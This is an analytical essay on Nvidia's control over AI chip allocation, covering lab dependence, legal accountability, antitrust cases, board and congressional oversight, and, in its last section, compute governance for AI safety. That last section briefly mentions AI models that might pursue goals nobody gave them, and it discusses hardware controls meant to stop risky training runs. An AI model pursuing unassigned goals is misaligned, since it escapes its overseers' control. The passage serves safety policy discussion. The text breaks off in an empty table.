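OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia chips, and it could not have replaced them quickly. If Nvidia had somehow kept all its new GPUs from reaching OpenAI from the start of 2026, OpenAI would have needed 5.2 million H100 equivalents from other suppliers within the year to quadruple its compute again. Google, AMD and Amazon together shipped 1.42 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 5.7 million a year at that rate. OpenAI would have had to take nearly all of their output, including the TPUs that Google wanted for itself.

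This is somewhat too pessimistic, because the rivals' output has grown since. The total computing power of the AI chips that all makers sell each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. But other buyers were also waiting for the rivals' chips, and OpenAI would have had to adapt its software. A complete cutoff would probably have delayed OpenAI by many months.

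It's much harder to see how Nvidia could have arranged such a cutoff. OpenAI rents its compute, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has added Google and Amazon as suppliers. Nvidia would have had to get all of them to turn away one of the world's largest cloud customers. It has some influence over CoreWeave, which it has helped to finance, but the hyperscalers are in a stronger position. Epoch AI estimates that five of them provided around half of Nvidia's revenue from its leading AI chips between 2023 and 2025. Nvidia would also have been harming OpenAI, in which it owns a large stake.

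OpenAI is now pursuing alternatives to Nvidia's chips. It intends to buy TPUs from Google, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026), which relied on one unnamed person and reported that the terms were not final. OpenAI has also advertised for an engineer to lead work on running and training its frontier models on TPUs, which suggests that it is serious about using them. It planned to start using its own chip, designed with Broadcom, before the end of 2026.

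This does not mean that OpenAI is leaving Nvidia. Jensen Huang wrote in August that OpenAI had committed to spend roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030. Parekh recalls that OpenAI began renting Google's TPUs in 2025, then reached a new deal with Nvidia and announced that it had no current plans to use TPUs. OpenAI may have been using Google's chips partly to bargain with Nvidia, which would work only if Nvidia believed that OpenAI could switch.

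Meta buys most of its chips directly, so a refusal by Nvidia would affect it sooner than it would affect a lab that rents. But Meta also had more compute to fall back on. At the end of 2025 it owned Nvidia GPUs equivalent to 1.84 million H100s and AMD chips equivalent to about 460,000. Roughly half of its working compute was probably used to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Meta could move some of those chips to its AI lab, at the expense of the business that funds the rest of the company. It has also signed contracts to rent compute from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius.

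Nvidia's allocation was probably not what held SpaceXAI back in the spring of 2026, although SpaceXAI seems the most exposed of the five, with the smallest fleet and nearly all of it from Nvidia. SpaceXAI leased a data center with 300,000 H100 equivalents to Anthropic, a competitor. A lab desperate for GPUs would be unlikely to do that, even while planning to expand another site. SpaceX may have found that the rent was worth more than another model.

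### The Chinese labs

China is the closest thing to a test of what happens when labs lose access to Nvidia's best chips, although US export law, rather than Nvidia, cut off that access. After the US tightened its controls on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, official shipments paused, and Huawei became China's leading source of AI compute by rated speed. In April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export the more powerful H200.

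These labs have fallen behind in compute, but they are still competing. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, such as those from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, were "not too far behind in quality". If losing Nvidia's newest chips were enough to keep a developer far from the frontier, China's labs should be much further behind.

Chinese labs still had older Nvidia chips, rented others abroad and used some smuggled ones. Epoch AI's ownership figures exclude the rented and smuggled chips. The labs also have Huawei, which has strong reasons to supply them. An American startup that Nvidia turned away could rent chips more easily, but no chipmaker would have as strong a reason to supply it. The Chinese experience is therefore better evidence that a chip shortage slows a developer than that any developer could survive one.

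### A new entrant

All four conditions are most likely to hold for a new lab with no cloud partner. It has no existing GPUs, so it has to acquire every one it uses, and it can't free any up from an advertising business or by delaying service to customers. If it plans to train on 100,000 GPUs and gets 50,000, it probably has to accept the full 129-day delay or train a smaller model.

Switching chip designs is also harder for a small team. Most young researchers have learned on Nvidia hardware. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) recorded 6,557 research citations for the RTX 4090, an Nvidia card for video games, against 264 for Groq's chips, the most cited from any startup. Anthropic told investors that the software it uses to divide work among different chips took "years of significant investment" to build. A new lab could avoid much of that effort by using only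 Google's TPUs from the start, but then Google, or another company that has TPUs, would have to accept it as a customer.

Getting access to TPUs through companies other than Google is becoming easier, though mainly for large customers. Some neoclouds, such as Fluidstack, already run TPUs in their own data centers, and Oracle will rent them out from 2027. Parekh notes that Oracle's TPUs will reportedly go to big customers Oracle shares with Google, so a startup may not benefit for some time.

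The obvious alternative is to rent Nvidia's GPUs, and the first obstacle is money. The example run uses about 309 million GPU-hours, which would cost $2.2 billion at the recent B300 rental price of $7.19 an hour, before any experiments or salaries. The same hours would have cost about $1 billion on a three-year contract at August 2025 prices, when a comparable GPU rented for about $3.30 an hour in a survey that Epoch AI cites. Labs that signed long contracts early therefore have a large advantage over a lab that starts renting now, and little of that advantage comes from Nvidia's queue.

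A startup with $200 million can't train this model even if Nvidia is generous. Nvidia's choices matter more to a startup that has raised $5 billion but has no agreement with a cloud. Cloud providers that are short of GPUs will tend to prefer tenants that can sign multi-year contracts, and Nvidia's reported demand for neoclouds' customer lists may strengthen that preference. Such a startup could still offer to pay more or buy from AMD. It could also approach an owner with a large cluster to spare, as Anthropic did, but very few clusters are that large.

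Even fewer developers may be able to train frontier models in the future. The five leading labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a determined renter could try to bid for a good deal of the rest. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute is growing faster than the total. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch AI, if the two had a 20% share and grew a third faster than the world's stock each year, they would have about 80% of it within five years. Growth in the total would probably slow them down before then, but an entrant in 2029 could find much less compute to rent.

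### Other bottlenecks

Nvidia's defenders can fairly argue that its allocation matters little if labs are held back by a lack of money or electricity, or if TSMC and the memory makers can't produce enough. One test is to ask which shortage would have to ease for a lab to train its model sooner.

Money is the limit for most would-be entrants, as the rental bill shows, and it is becoming a concern for the largest companies too. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025. Industry investment in AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year, and capital spending was taking most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. That pace can't continue for long unless AI brings in far more revenue. But in 2026 the leading labs could still raise the money. GPU rents rose about 30% in the first months of the year, which also suggests the labs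 had the funds to buy.

Electricity and construction can hold back a lab that has both money and chips, and a lab waiting for a substation gains nothing from getting its chips from Nvidia sooner. The 100,000 GPUs in the example would draw about 209 megawatts with their servers and networking, before cooling, or roughly as much as 165,000 American homes. Few sites can supply that at short notice. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. So between a fifth and two fifths of that compute may have been in transit, in warehouses or in unfinished buildings. Epoch AI based these estimates on assumed typical delays, not a count of idle machines.

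Packaging and memory are different because their scarcity creates the queue for Nvidia's chips. Suppliers may be to blame for the shortage, but Nvidia still decides which customers get fewer chips than they want.

These limits have slowed growth without stopping it. The 2025 *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027 modeled the bottlenecks in the chip supply chain and projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from about 10 million H100 equivalents that March. That implies between 18 and 19 million by the end of the year, a little less than chipmakers had sold by then.

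TSMC arguably makes a more basic choice than Nvidia does, since how it divides its capacity helps determine how many TPUs or AMD chips exist for a lab that wants to avoid Nvidia. A lab that switches from GPUs to TPUs still relies on TSMC. But TSMC sells to chip designers, so it has no obvious way to single out an AI lab. To harm OpenAI, it would have to cut Nvidia's supply, which would hurt every other Nvidia customer too. TSMC therefore has more power than Nvidia over how many chips are made and which designs get made, but less over individual buyers.

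Nvidia can also affect the supply of alternatives, because the capacity it reserves at TSMC may be part of the reason a lab finds TPUs scarce. The compute in Google's own TPUs still rose fourfold in 2025, from 0.92 million to 3.73 million H100 equivalents, while the compute in its Nvidia GPUs rose less than threefold. Google might have grown even faster if Nvidia had reserved less, but nobody could determine that without seeing TSMC's orders. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers have since grown sharply, so 2025 may not be a good guide to 2027.

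### Exclusion, delay and influence

Nvidia almost certainly can't keep an established lab from training frontier models. Google has its own chips, and Anthropic has access to enough of Google's and Amazon's. Meta and SpaceXAI already own large fleets of chips. A cutoff would hurt OpenAI most, but Nvidia would need help from several cloud providers that have strong reasons to refuse. Nvidia could more plausibly exclude a well-funded newcomer with no cloud partner and no experience with other chips. Very few companies fit that description, and nobody has publicly identified one that failed to train a frontier model because Nvidia wouldn't supply it.

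Nvidia has more power to delay labs. OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI all plan around its next products, and in the short run other chipmakers couldn't replace a large delivery that came late. These labs could usually protect their most important run by taking chips from other work, so a late delivery might set that model back by weeks and the next one by longer. Anthropic would lose less, and DeepMind very little. A newcomer would be set back by the full length of the delay, and four months without a product could be enough to make its investors give up.

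Influence requires much less power than either. The established labs can bargain over Nvidia's conditions, and OpenAI's interest in TPUs has probably improved its bargaining position even if it never trains a model on them. A startup has little to bargain with. If Nvidia told a startup's cloud provider to ask who owned the startup and how it planned to use the chips, the startup would probably answer.

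## Is Nvidia answerable to anyone for how it allocates?

A startup that told its cloud provider how it planned to use its chips would have no right to know what Nvidia did with that information. If the provider's next delivery then came late, the startup could complain only to the provider, which might not know the reason either. Four tests help show how accountable a company is for such decisions: whether it publishes its rules, whether it gives reasons for its decisions, whether a customer can appeal to someone who didn't make the decision, and whether anyone outside the company can penalize it for a bad one.

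An American electric utility passes all four, at least on paper. It files its prices and terms of service with a state commission and must give notice and a reason before it disconnects a customer. The customer can complain to the commission, which can order the utility to change its decision and in many states can fine it. The comparison suggests what full accountability would involve, though few people would hold a chip designer to that standard in normal times.

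### Four tests

Nvidia does poorly on published rules. Jensen Huang's "first in, first out" is a rule of sorts, and a customer could quote it back to him, but he gave it in a podcast interview and it leaves much to judgment. The public learned of the new conditions for neoclouds from a news report. Huang added one principle on December 3, 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee under oath that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). That principle puts America ahead of other countries but doesn't determine which American company comes first.

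Customers may have a limited legal right to an explanation. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Commercial Code, a sales law that covers sellers who can't fill all their orders because of an event neither side expected. The seller must divide its supply among customers in a "fair and reasonable" way, warn each buyer of the delay, and estimate how much that buyer will get. But this protects only buyers with firm contracts, and those contracts can change the terms. The seller can also keep some supply for regular customers who have no contract. And a court might doubt that a chip shortage in its fourth year was unexpected.

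Outside those terms, Nvidia chooses what explanation, if any, to give a customer. Windows Central's *Former AMD boss brands NVIDIA "the GPU cartel"* (2024) quotes Scott Herkelman, a former executive at the rival chipmaker AMD, who alleged that Nvidia punishes disloyal customers by not shipping to them. He offered no documents, and an unexplained delay would look much the same to a customer even if Nvidia were not punishing anyone.

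No independent body hears appeals against Nvidia's allocation decisions. The head of a large company can call Huang or invite him to dinner, but the founder of a small neocloud probably can't. A customer with a firm delivery date could sue for breach of contract, but it would still need Nvidia for its next generation of machines.

Nvidia's position is really uncertain only on the fourth test. Several governments could punish the company if its allocation broke competition law. Some have been investigating it for years, but none has yet penalized it over allocation.

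### The objection to power itself

Even if Nvidia has always allocated its chips fairly, the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit would still see a problem. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if they never do. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may let the slave do as he likes, but he could change his mind at any time, so the slave has to keep his favor.

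A neocloud that has received every GPU on time can be in a similar position, though with far less at stake. If Nvidia could delay its next order without giving a reason, the neocloud has grounds to be careful about meeting AMD or criticizing Nvidia in public, even if Nvidia never threatens anyone. Pettit's remedy is to give the weaker party ways to contest decisions, so that the stronger one has to consider the weaker party's interests. Rules, reasons, appeals and penalties all do that, so a company with a spotless record could still be at fault for lacking them.

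The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson applies a similar idea to companies in *Private Government* (2017). She says that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and back them with sanctions, and that it is private when those receiving the orders have no standing to demand reasons or a say. She is writing about the American workplace, where an employer can often fire someone for what they say or do in their own time. Anderson compares the usual defense, that a worker can quit, to denying that Mussolini was a dictator because Italians could emigrate.

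Anderson's argument applies only partly to Nvidia. A demand that a neocloud name its customers or get no chips is an order backed by a sanction, and the neocloud has no vote on it. But the people Anderson worries about can lose their rent money and health insurance, whereas a company like Microsoft is not demeaned by having to be polite to a supplier. If Nvidia's power over companies is objectionable in itself, that must be because of its effects on people, such as founders who dare not complain or members of the public who have no say in which labs get to build very powerful AI.

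A further reply is that almost everyone has some power to withhold things that others need. The only plumber in a small town could refuse to come out on a freezing night, but few people would say he dominates the town. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue against Pettit that a person's freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a power that its holder will almost certainly never use takes away very little of it. Pettit answers that it matters why interference is unlikely, because relying on someone's good nature is different from being protected against them.

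Nvidia is unlikely to cut off OpenAI because it would need several cloud providers to cooperate and would lose a great deal of money. OpenAI's access to chips therefore doesn't depend on Huang's goodwill, and Pettit would have little to object to. A new neocloud with a half-finished building, no contract for other chips and a loan that depends on Nvidia's guarantee has no such protection. The argument from domination is therefore strong for that neocloud but weak for the hyperscalers.

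### The case for the seller's freedom

Choosing customers is an ordinary part of running a business. A seller may doubt that a buyer will pay, dislike how the buyer treats staff, or prefer someone it has known for years. If the law required a good reason for every refusal, an official or judge would have to decide which reasons were good, and could also be mistaken, slow or open to lobbying. Nvidia can also argue that it took the risks, because it has promised suppliers $390 billion and would have reason to promise less if someone else could later decide who received the chips.

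Competition and reputation are supposed to make Nvidia treat its customers fairly. A customer that feels mistreated can give its next order to AMD or Google, or design its own chip, as OpenAI has. A company that plans to sell to the same buyers for decades also has good reason not to cheat them, and Huang has given a version of this argument for not raising prices in a shortage.

Both restraints work less well in a shortage. AMD may have few chips to spare for a customer that Nvidia has let down. Reputation restrains Nvidia only if customers can recognize unfair treatment, and they usually can't check why a delivery is late. Both also protect customers roughly in proportion to their size, since Nvidia would lose more business if Microsoft left than if a small customer did. The case for the seller's freedom is therefore strongest when chips are plentiful, and it could become convincing again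 within a year or two if the shortage ends.

### What American competition law can reach

A refusal to deal is a company's decision not to supply a customer or rival. American law has allowed most such refusals since *United States v. Colgate* (1919), a case about a soap maker that wouldn't sell to shops that cut its prices. The Supreme Court held that a company may choose its customers, and may announce in advance when it will refuse to sell, as long as it isn't trying to create or keep a monopoly.

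*Aspen Skiing* (1985) is the best-known exception. One company owned three of the four ski areas at Aspen, Colorado, and for years it had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement and wouldn't sell its rival lift tickets even at full retail price. The Court upheld a verdict against the company because it had abandoned a profitable arrangement and turned down immediate sales without a convincing business reason, apparently to weaken a smaller competitor.

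The Court narrowed the exception in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a case closer to the complaints about Nvidia. Verizon owned the local telephone network in New York and had to let rival phone companies use it. A customer of one rival alleged that Verizon had filled rivals' orders late, or not at all, to drive away their customers. The Court ruled for Verizon and placed *Aspen Skiing* at or near the limit of what the law forbids. It worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and leave judges setting prices and quantities. It also gave weight to the telecom regulators who already supervised Verizon and had made it pay for the same failures. Nobody supervises Nvidia's queue, so that part of the reasoning would help Nvidia less.

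Retaliation is easier to challenge in court. In *Lorain Journal* (1951), the only daily newspaper in an Ohio town refused to carry advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new radio station. The Supreme Court found an illegal attempt to monopolize, because the newspaper was using its customers' dependence to deprive a competitor of business. If Nvidia delayed orders because a customer had bought AMD's chips, a prosecutor would cite this case ahead of *Aspen Skiing*, but would still need evidence that the purchase was the reason for the delay.

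Favoritism between two AI labs is different, because neither lab competes with Nvidia in selling chips. If Nvidia serves one first because Huang finds its founder more impressive, that may be unfair to the other lab without protecting Nvidia's monopoly, and American monopoly law would almost certainly allow it. The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 restricts charging competing buyers different prices for the same goods, but it lets sellers choose their customers, and Nvidia says it quotes everyone the same price.

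### What European law adds

European law puts more duties on dominant companies, which have a "special responsibility" not to harm competition. Courts generally presume that a company is dominant if its market share is above 50%. Nvidia supplied about 65.5% of the computing power that the five large designers shipped in late 2025. If Google's TPUs are left out because Google kept many of them for itself, Nvidia's share rises to 84% (65.5 ÷ 78).

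In *United Brands* (1978), a banana company stopped supplying a Danish distributor after the distributor took part in a rival's advertising campaign. The European Court of Justice held that a dominant company can't cut off a long-standing customer whose orders are ordinary, and that any steps it takes to defend its interests must be proportionate. A neocloud that lost its deliveries after buying AMD's chips would have a strong case under this rule.

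The EU treaty also forbids a dominant company from giving equivalent customers different terms in a way that puts some at a competitive disadvantage, so Nvidia could break European law by favoring one lab over another. The court limited this rule in *MEO* (2018), where a Portuguese television company complained of paying more than a competitor for music and performance rights. It held that unequal treatment must tend to distort competition between the customers. A four-month delay in training a frontier model would probably meet that test more easily than a small difference in fees.

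An older case is even closer to Nvidia's situation. During the oil crisis of 1973–74, BP cut its deliveries to ABG, a Dutch buying group, much more sharply than its deliveries to other customers. The European Commission decided that customers in a shortage depend completely on their usual suppliers, who must therefore share out what they have fairly. The Court of Justice overturned the decision in 1978. BP had ended its regular supply contract with ABG about a year before the crisis, and the court accepted that BP could supply its regular customers first. Nvidia could rely on that judgment if it put established cloud providers ahead of newcomers, even though newcomers have the fewest alternatives.

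| What Nvidia might do | Under US competition law | Under EU competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Serve one lab before another because it likes the founder | Almost certainly lawful | Unlawful if it distorts competition between the labs |
| Delay a customer because it also buys AMD's chips | Probably unlawful if the delays help preserve a monopoly | Probably unlawful |
| Stop supplying a cloud company that designs its own chips | Usually lawful, unless the facts resemble *Aspen Skiing* | Possibly unlawful if the company was a regular customer and Nvidia had no objective reason |
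| Favor a lab in which it owns shares | Usually lawful | As with any favored lab, but Nvidia's financial interest would strengthen the case |

All the European answers assume that Nvidia is dominant and that the conduct affects trade within the EU. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $41 billion for Nvidia based on analysts' sales forecasts for its current fiscal year. In a civil monopoly case, the US Justice Department instead asks a court to order changes. Injured customers can sue for three times their losses, though they may be unwilling to sue Nvidia.

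### Where the investigations stand

The US Justice Department has the most active investigation. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, recounts that the department sent out questionnaires in 2024 and, according to Bloomberg, a subpoena that September, though Nvidia said at the time that it hadn't received one. The inquiry covered allocation from the start, since officials wanted to know whether customers who used only Nvidia's chips, or bought its complete systems, got better prices or earlier deliveries. They also wanted to know whether the company made it hard to switch suppliers.

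The investigation is still open two years later, according to *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026). The department is also examining two of Nvidia's deals. *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department is examining whether Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, instead of buying the company, to avoid a merger review. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) says the department is also asking whether the $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, would give Nvidia control of an important distribution point for AI. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* lists pressure on customers among the concerns. If Nvidia expands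 into its customers' own markets, more of its supply decisions will affect companies it competes with, and the law is stricter about such decisions.

Nvidia is also involved in federal inquiries that are not about competition. The Justice Department subpoenaed the company in an investigation of chip smuggling, according to ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026). A department official told Newsweek on December 3 that it had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. *美国司法部对英伟达启动多项调查* (杨, 2026), which summarizes a report by the news site Semafor, describes the antitrust inquiry as separate from those into Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia's chips. It adds that nothing suggests the department plans criminal charges against Nvidia or Huang.

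France has gone further than the EU as a whole. Its competition authority raided Nvidia's French offices in September 2023 and published a study of the AI industry in June 2024, warning of price fixing, restricted supply, unfair contract terms and discrimination by chip suppliers. The study described risks in the sector and didn't rule against any company, so Kirkwood overstates it by reading it as a finding that Nvidia was probably abusing its position. Reuters reported soon afterward that formal charges were coming, but by the end of 2025 the authority had publicly confirmed only that it was investigating. The European Commission began informally collecting views on the GPU market in 2023 but hadn't opened a formal case by the end of 2025.

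Kirkwood thinks governments that want more AI infrastructure may be reluctant to fight Nvidia because they depend on its chips. That would explain the slow progress in Europe, but so would the difficulty of the cases. The Justice Department has opened new inquiries even though the administration wants American AI companies to win, which counts somewhat against the theory.

The slow pace of antitrust cases may protect Nvidia more than politics does. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the court first ruled on remedies in September 2025. A case filed against Nvidia tomorrow would, at the same pace, reach that point in late 2031. A neocloud that went bankrupt in 2026 because its GPUs came three months late would gain little from a remedy that late. The prospect of such a case may already make Nvidia more careful, though.

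### China's conditions on Mellanox

China is the only government known to have explicitly required Nvidia to supply customers fairly. In 2019 Nvidia agreed to buy Mellanox, an Israeli company whose networking equipment links chips in data centers. Mellanox had a large business in China, so the deal needed approval from the Chinese competition regulator. The European Commission cleared the deal without conditions, but the Chinese regulator approved it in April 2020 only after Nvidia promised to keep supplying its GPUs and Mellanox's equipment to China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Nvidia also promised not to force customers to buy the two together, and to keep each product working with other companies' hardware. It could ask to be released from these promises after six years.

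Some of the conditions Nvidia agreed to were not made public. Tim Teter, the company's general counsel, told two House committees on December 2, 2026 that Nvidia had also promised to keep Mellanox's engineering operations and staff in Israel. He believed the regulator feared that moving them to the United States could cut off Chinese customers, according to ABC News' *Nvidia agreed to ‘non public’ conditions with China to get key technology* (2026). Teter said Nvidia had planned to keep the operation there anyway, and he objected when lawmakers called the terms confidential, preferring "non-public". The Republican chairmen called it a "secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026). On Teter's account, it was a concession to a merger regulator. Such concessions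 are common in large takeovers, though companies don't usually hide the terms from the public.

These conditions gave Chinese buyers, unlike American ones, a written promise of fair supply and a regulator that could punish Nvidia for breaking it. They also exposed Nvidia to conflicting laws. From 2022 the United States barred it from selling its best chips to China, and Nvidia designed weaker ones for that market. In December 2024 China opened an investigation into whether Nvidia had broken its promises, and in September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that the company had violated competition law. Many observers saw this as retaliation for the export controls.

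It isn't clear whether the case is over. Kirkwood writes that China dropped it after a trade agreement with the United States in late 2025. But according to a summary of Nvidia's February 2026 annual report by Game Industry Library (2026), the company still faced possible penalties and restrictions in China because of the preliminary findings. The White House had announced that China would end its investigations of American chip companies, but that doesn't show that the regulator closed the case. Companies also tend to keep a risk in their filings until it has clearly passed, so the case may be dormant. Either way, Chinese customers' right to fair treatment now seems to depend heavily on relations between the United States and China.

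### The board and the investors

Nvidia's directors can remove the chief executive, and in November 2026 they briefly had to manage without him. On November 12, Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that Jensen Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. Colette Kress became interim chief executive, and the board appointed Harvey Jones as its first chair. The resignation followed press reports about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. According to those reports, US intelligence officials suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence. He later testified that he hadn't believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information.

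Huang was back 11 days later. On November 17 the board had ruled out his return (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*), but on November 23 it voted unanimously to bring him back. Nvidia said that talks with Huang had satisfied the directors about his candor, and that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made them confident he posed no national security risk. Huang told senators that President Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job. He also said that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The administration had a channel to the directors that an ordinary customer waiting for GPUs does not have, though these contacts don't prove that the White House changed the board's mind.

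Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had doubts about the reinstatement. He told the House committees that he had "personal feelings" about it, partly because he believed Huang had withheld information from him, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Huang acknowledged to the Senate that he hadn't volunteered his affairs to the board, and said the directors hadn't asked him directly until recently.

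The board has since strengthened its oversight. Independent directors, with outside lawyers, are still investigating the reported foreign intelligence effort against Huang. A new National Security and Export Control Committee, also made up entirely of independent directors, oversees trade compliance and national security risks. Nvidia is looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to a separate board committee. Huang has created the post of vice president of global intelligence and made the chief security officer report directly to him.

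The new committee could make it harder for Nvidia to overlook a customer that smuggles chips, but its stated job doesn't include asking whether one lawful customer waited longer than another. The compliance officer's job is broader and could in principle cover allocation, for example by requiring employees to disclose personal or financial ties to a customer before they change its place in the queue. Nvidia hasn't announced such a rule, which would cost little and would apply to Huang too.

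Investors can hold directors to account by voting them out, selling their shares, or suing. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to monitor serious legal risks, or ignore clear warnings. Under federal securities law, investors can recover losses that a company caused by misleading them. An investor suit over Huang's departure and return would therefore depend on what the directors knew and what the company disclosed. It could make internal documents public, and some of those might happen to concern a customer's supply.

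Shareholders and customers want different things. If Nvidia earned more by favoring its largest buyers, a director who cared only about the share price would have no reason to object, and a neocloud at the back of the queue would have no claim as a customer. Shareholders would object to favoritism if it drove away business or risked an antitrust case, which gives customers some indirect protection, mostly against favoritism that hurts Nvidia.

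### What Congress can compel, and what it has asked

Congress has more power than any customer to get information from Nvidia. A committee can subpoena documents and witnesses, and a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. The committee can't fine Nvidia or order it to deliver chips, though Congress can change the law.

A committee relies on cooperation until it uses a subpoena. In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, invited Huang to testify on export controls and Nvidia's business in China. He declined and offered lawmakers a tour of the company's headquarters, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales*. After the scandal, two House committees questioned him for more than 11 hours on December 1, and he appeared before the Senate committee two days later.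 In the 253-page House transcript, he said "I do not recall" 138 times, by the count in NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). Putting a witness under oath doesn't help much when he says he can't recall, but documents can help.

More demands are likely. Tim Scott, the Senate committee's Republican chairman, said he would require Nvidia to preserve all records related to the hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senator Pete Ricketts wants to subpoena Nvidia's directors. The committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reports a separate inquiry by the senior Democrats on two other committees, who can't issue subpoenas on their own because they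 are in the minority.

The questions so far have mostly been about China. Lawmakers asked Huang and Teter about smuggling, customer checks, Megaspeed, Mellanox and the affair. *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) adds the administration's expected share of revenue from chip sales to China and its part in the controversy over Huang. Scott was talking about export controls when he asked in his opening statement whether companies could be trusted with America's most sensitive technology without "perpetual oversight". No committee has made Nvidia's treatment of lawful customers a subject of its investigation, though somebody may have asked about the queue for chips in the hundreds of pages of testimony.

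A committee could check whether Nvidia follows Huang's rule by requesting the dates on every large GPU order since 2023, from purchase to delivery, and any messages about moving a customer up or down the queue. Nvidia would object that the records reveal its customers' plans, which is a fair concern, but committees can review sensitive business records in private. The request is fairly modest, and a committee could have answers in months, while an antitrust case would take years.

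## How could decisions about chip supply make AI safer?

Lawmakers have mostly asked Nvidia about China, but some AI researchers think its control over chip supply could also be used to make AI safer. If a frontier model needs tens of thousands of chips that very few companies can make, whoever controls the supply could slow or stop a developer that takes dangerous risks. These researchers worry about models that could help someone design a virus or attack a power grid, and about models that might pursue goals nobody gave them.

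### Why chips are a good place to intervene

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for using chip supply to make AI safer. Its 19 authors include researchers from OpenAI and several universities. The paper compares chips with the data, algorithms and skilled people a lab also needs. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and a free country can do little to control what engineers know or whom they work for.

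Chips are relatively easy to govern for four reasons. A cluster big enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide, because it fills a large building and uses a great deal of electricity. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Regulators can count chips and measure their speed. And very few companies can make them. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), while many steps in the supply chain for advanced chips depend on a single company.

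Nvidia has become a somewhat weaker point of control since 2024. Sastry and colleagues put its share of the data-center GPU market above 90%, but labs now also make heavy use of Google's and Amazon's chips. TSMC is still very hard to avoid.

Governments could instead regulate how people use finished models, as they do with most products. Sastry and colleagues think this would come too late for the worst risks. Running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it, so a regulator would struggle to find every copy once someone had leaked or stolen the model. A dangerous model could also do harm inside the company that built it, before any release.

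Compute is only a rough guide to danger. A small model that specializes in biology might be riskier than a huge chatbot. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer chips each year, so any limit on compute gradually becomes less effective. The paper proposes using the time these limits provide to prepare, for example by giving large amounts of compute to people building defenses against the attacks that small developers will eventually be able to mount.

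### Seeing, steering and enforcing

Sastry and colleagues describe three uses of compute, which they call visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who has the chips and what they are doing with them. A government could require compute providers to report very large training runs, or keep a register of every advanced chip and its owner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that if inspectors could account for nearly all AI chips and confirm that they were being used harmlessly, governments could be confident that nobody was secretly training a dangerous model. Finding out what a chip is doing is harder than locating it, because its low-level instructions reveal little and customers want to keep their work private. But inspectors can often distinguish training a model from running it for users without reading the data, since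 running it for users produces constant internet traffic.

Allocating chips influences who builds which AI systems, and when. A government could offer cheap compute to researchers working on cyberdefense or vaccines, so that defenses are ready before the threats arrive. It could also reduce the total supply of chips to slow AI development overall.

Enforcement means making developers follow the rules, and some of it could be built into the hardware. A limit on how many chips can exchange data at high speed would make a large training run much slower, and a chip that needed approval from several parties would prevent any one of them from starting a risky run alone. The three uses overlap, since a seller that withholds chips from a developer for breaking a safety rule is using allocation to enforce the rule.

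The paper leaves open who should do all this. It counts company executives as "policymakers" along with governments, and its authors disagree about which measures would be desirable. Proposals for using chip supply to make AI safer can be sorted by who makes the decision:

| Who decides | Condition for getting chips | Evidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
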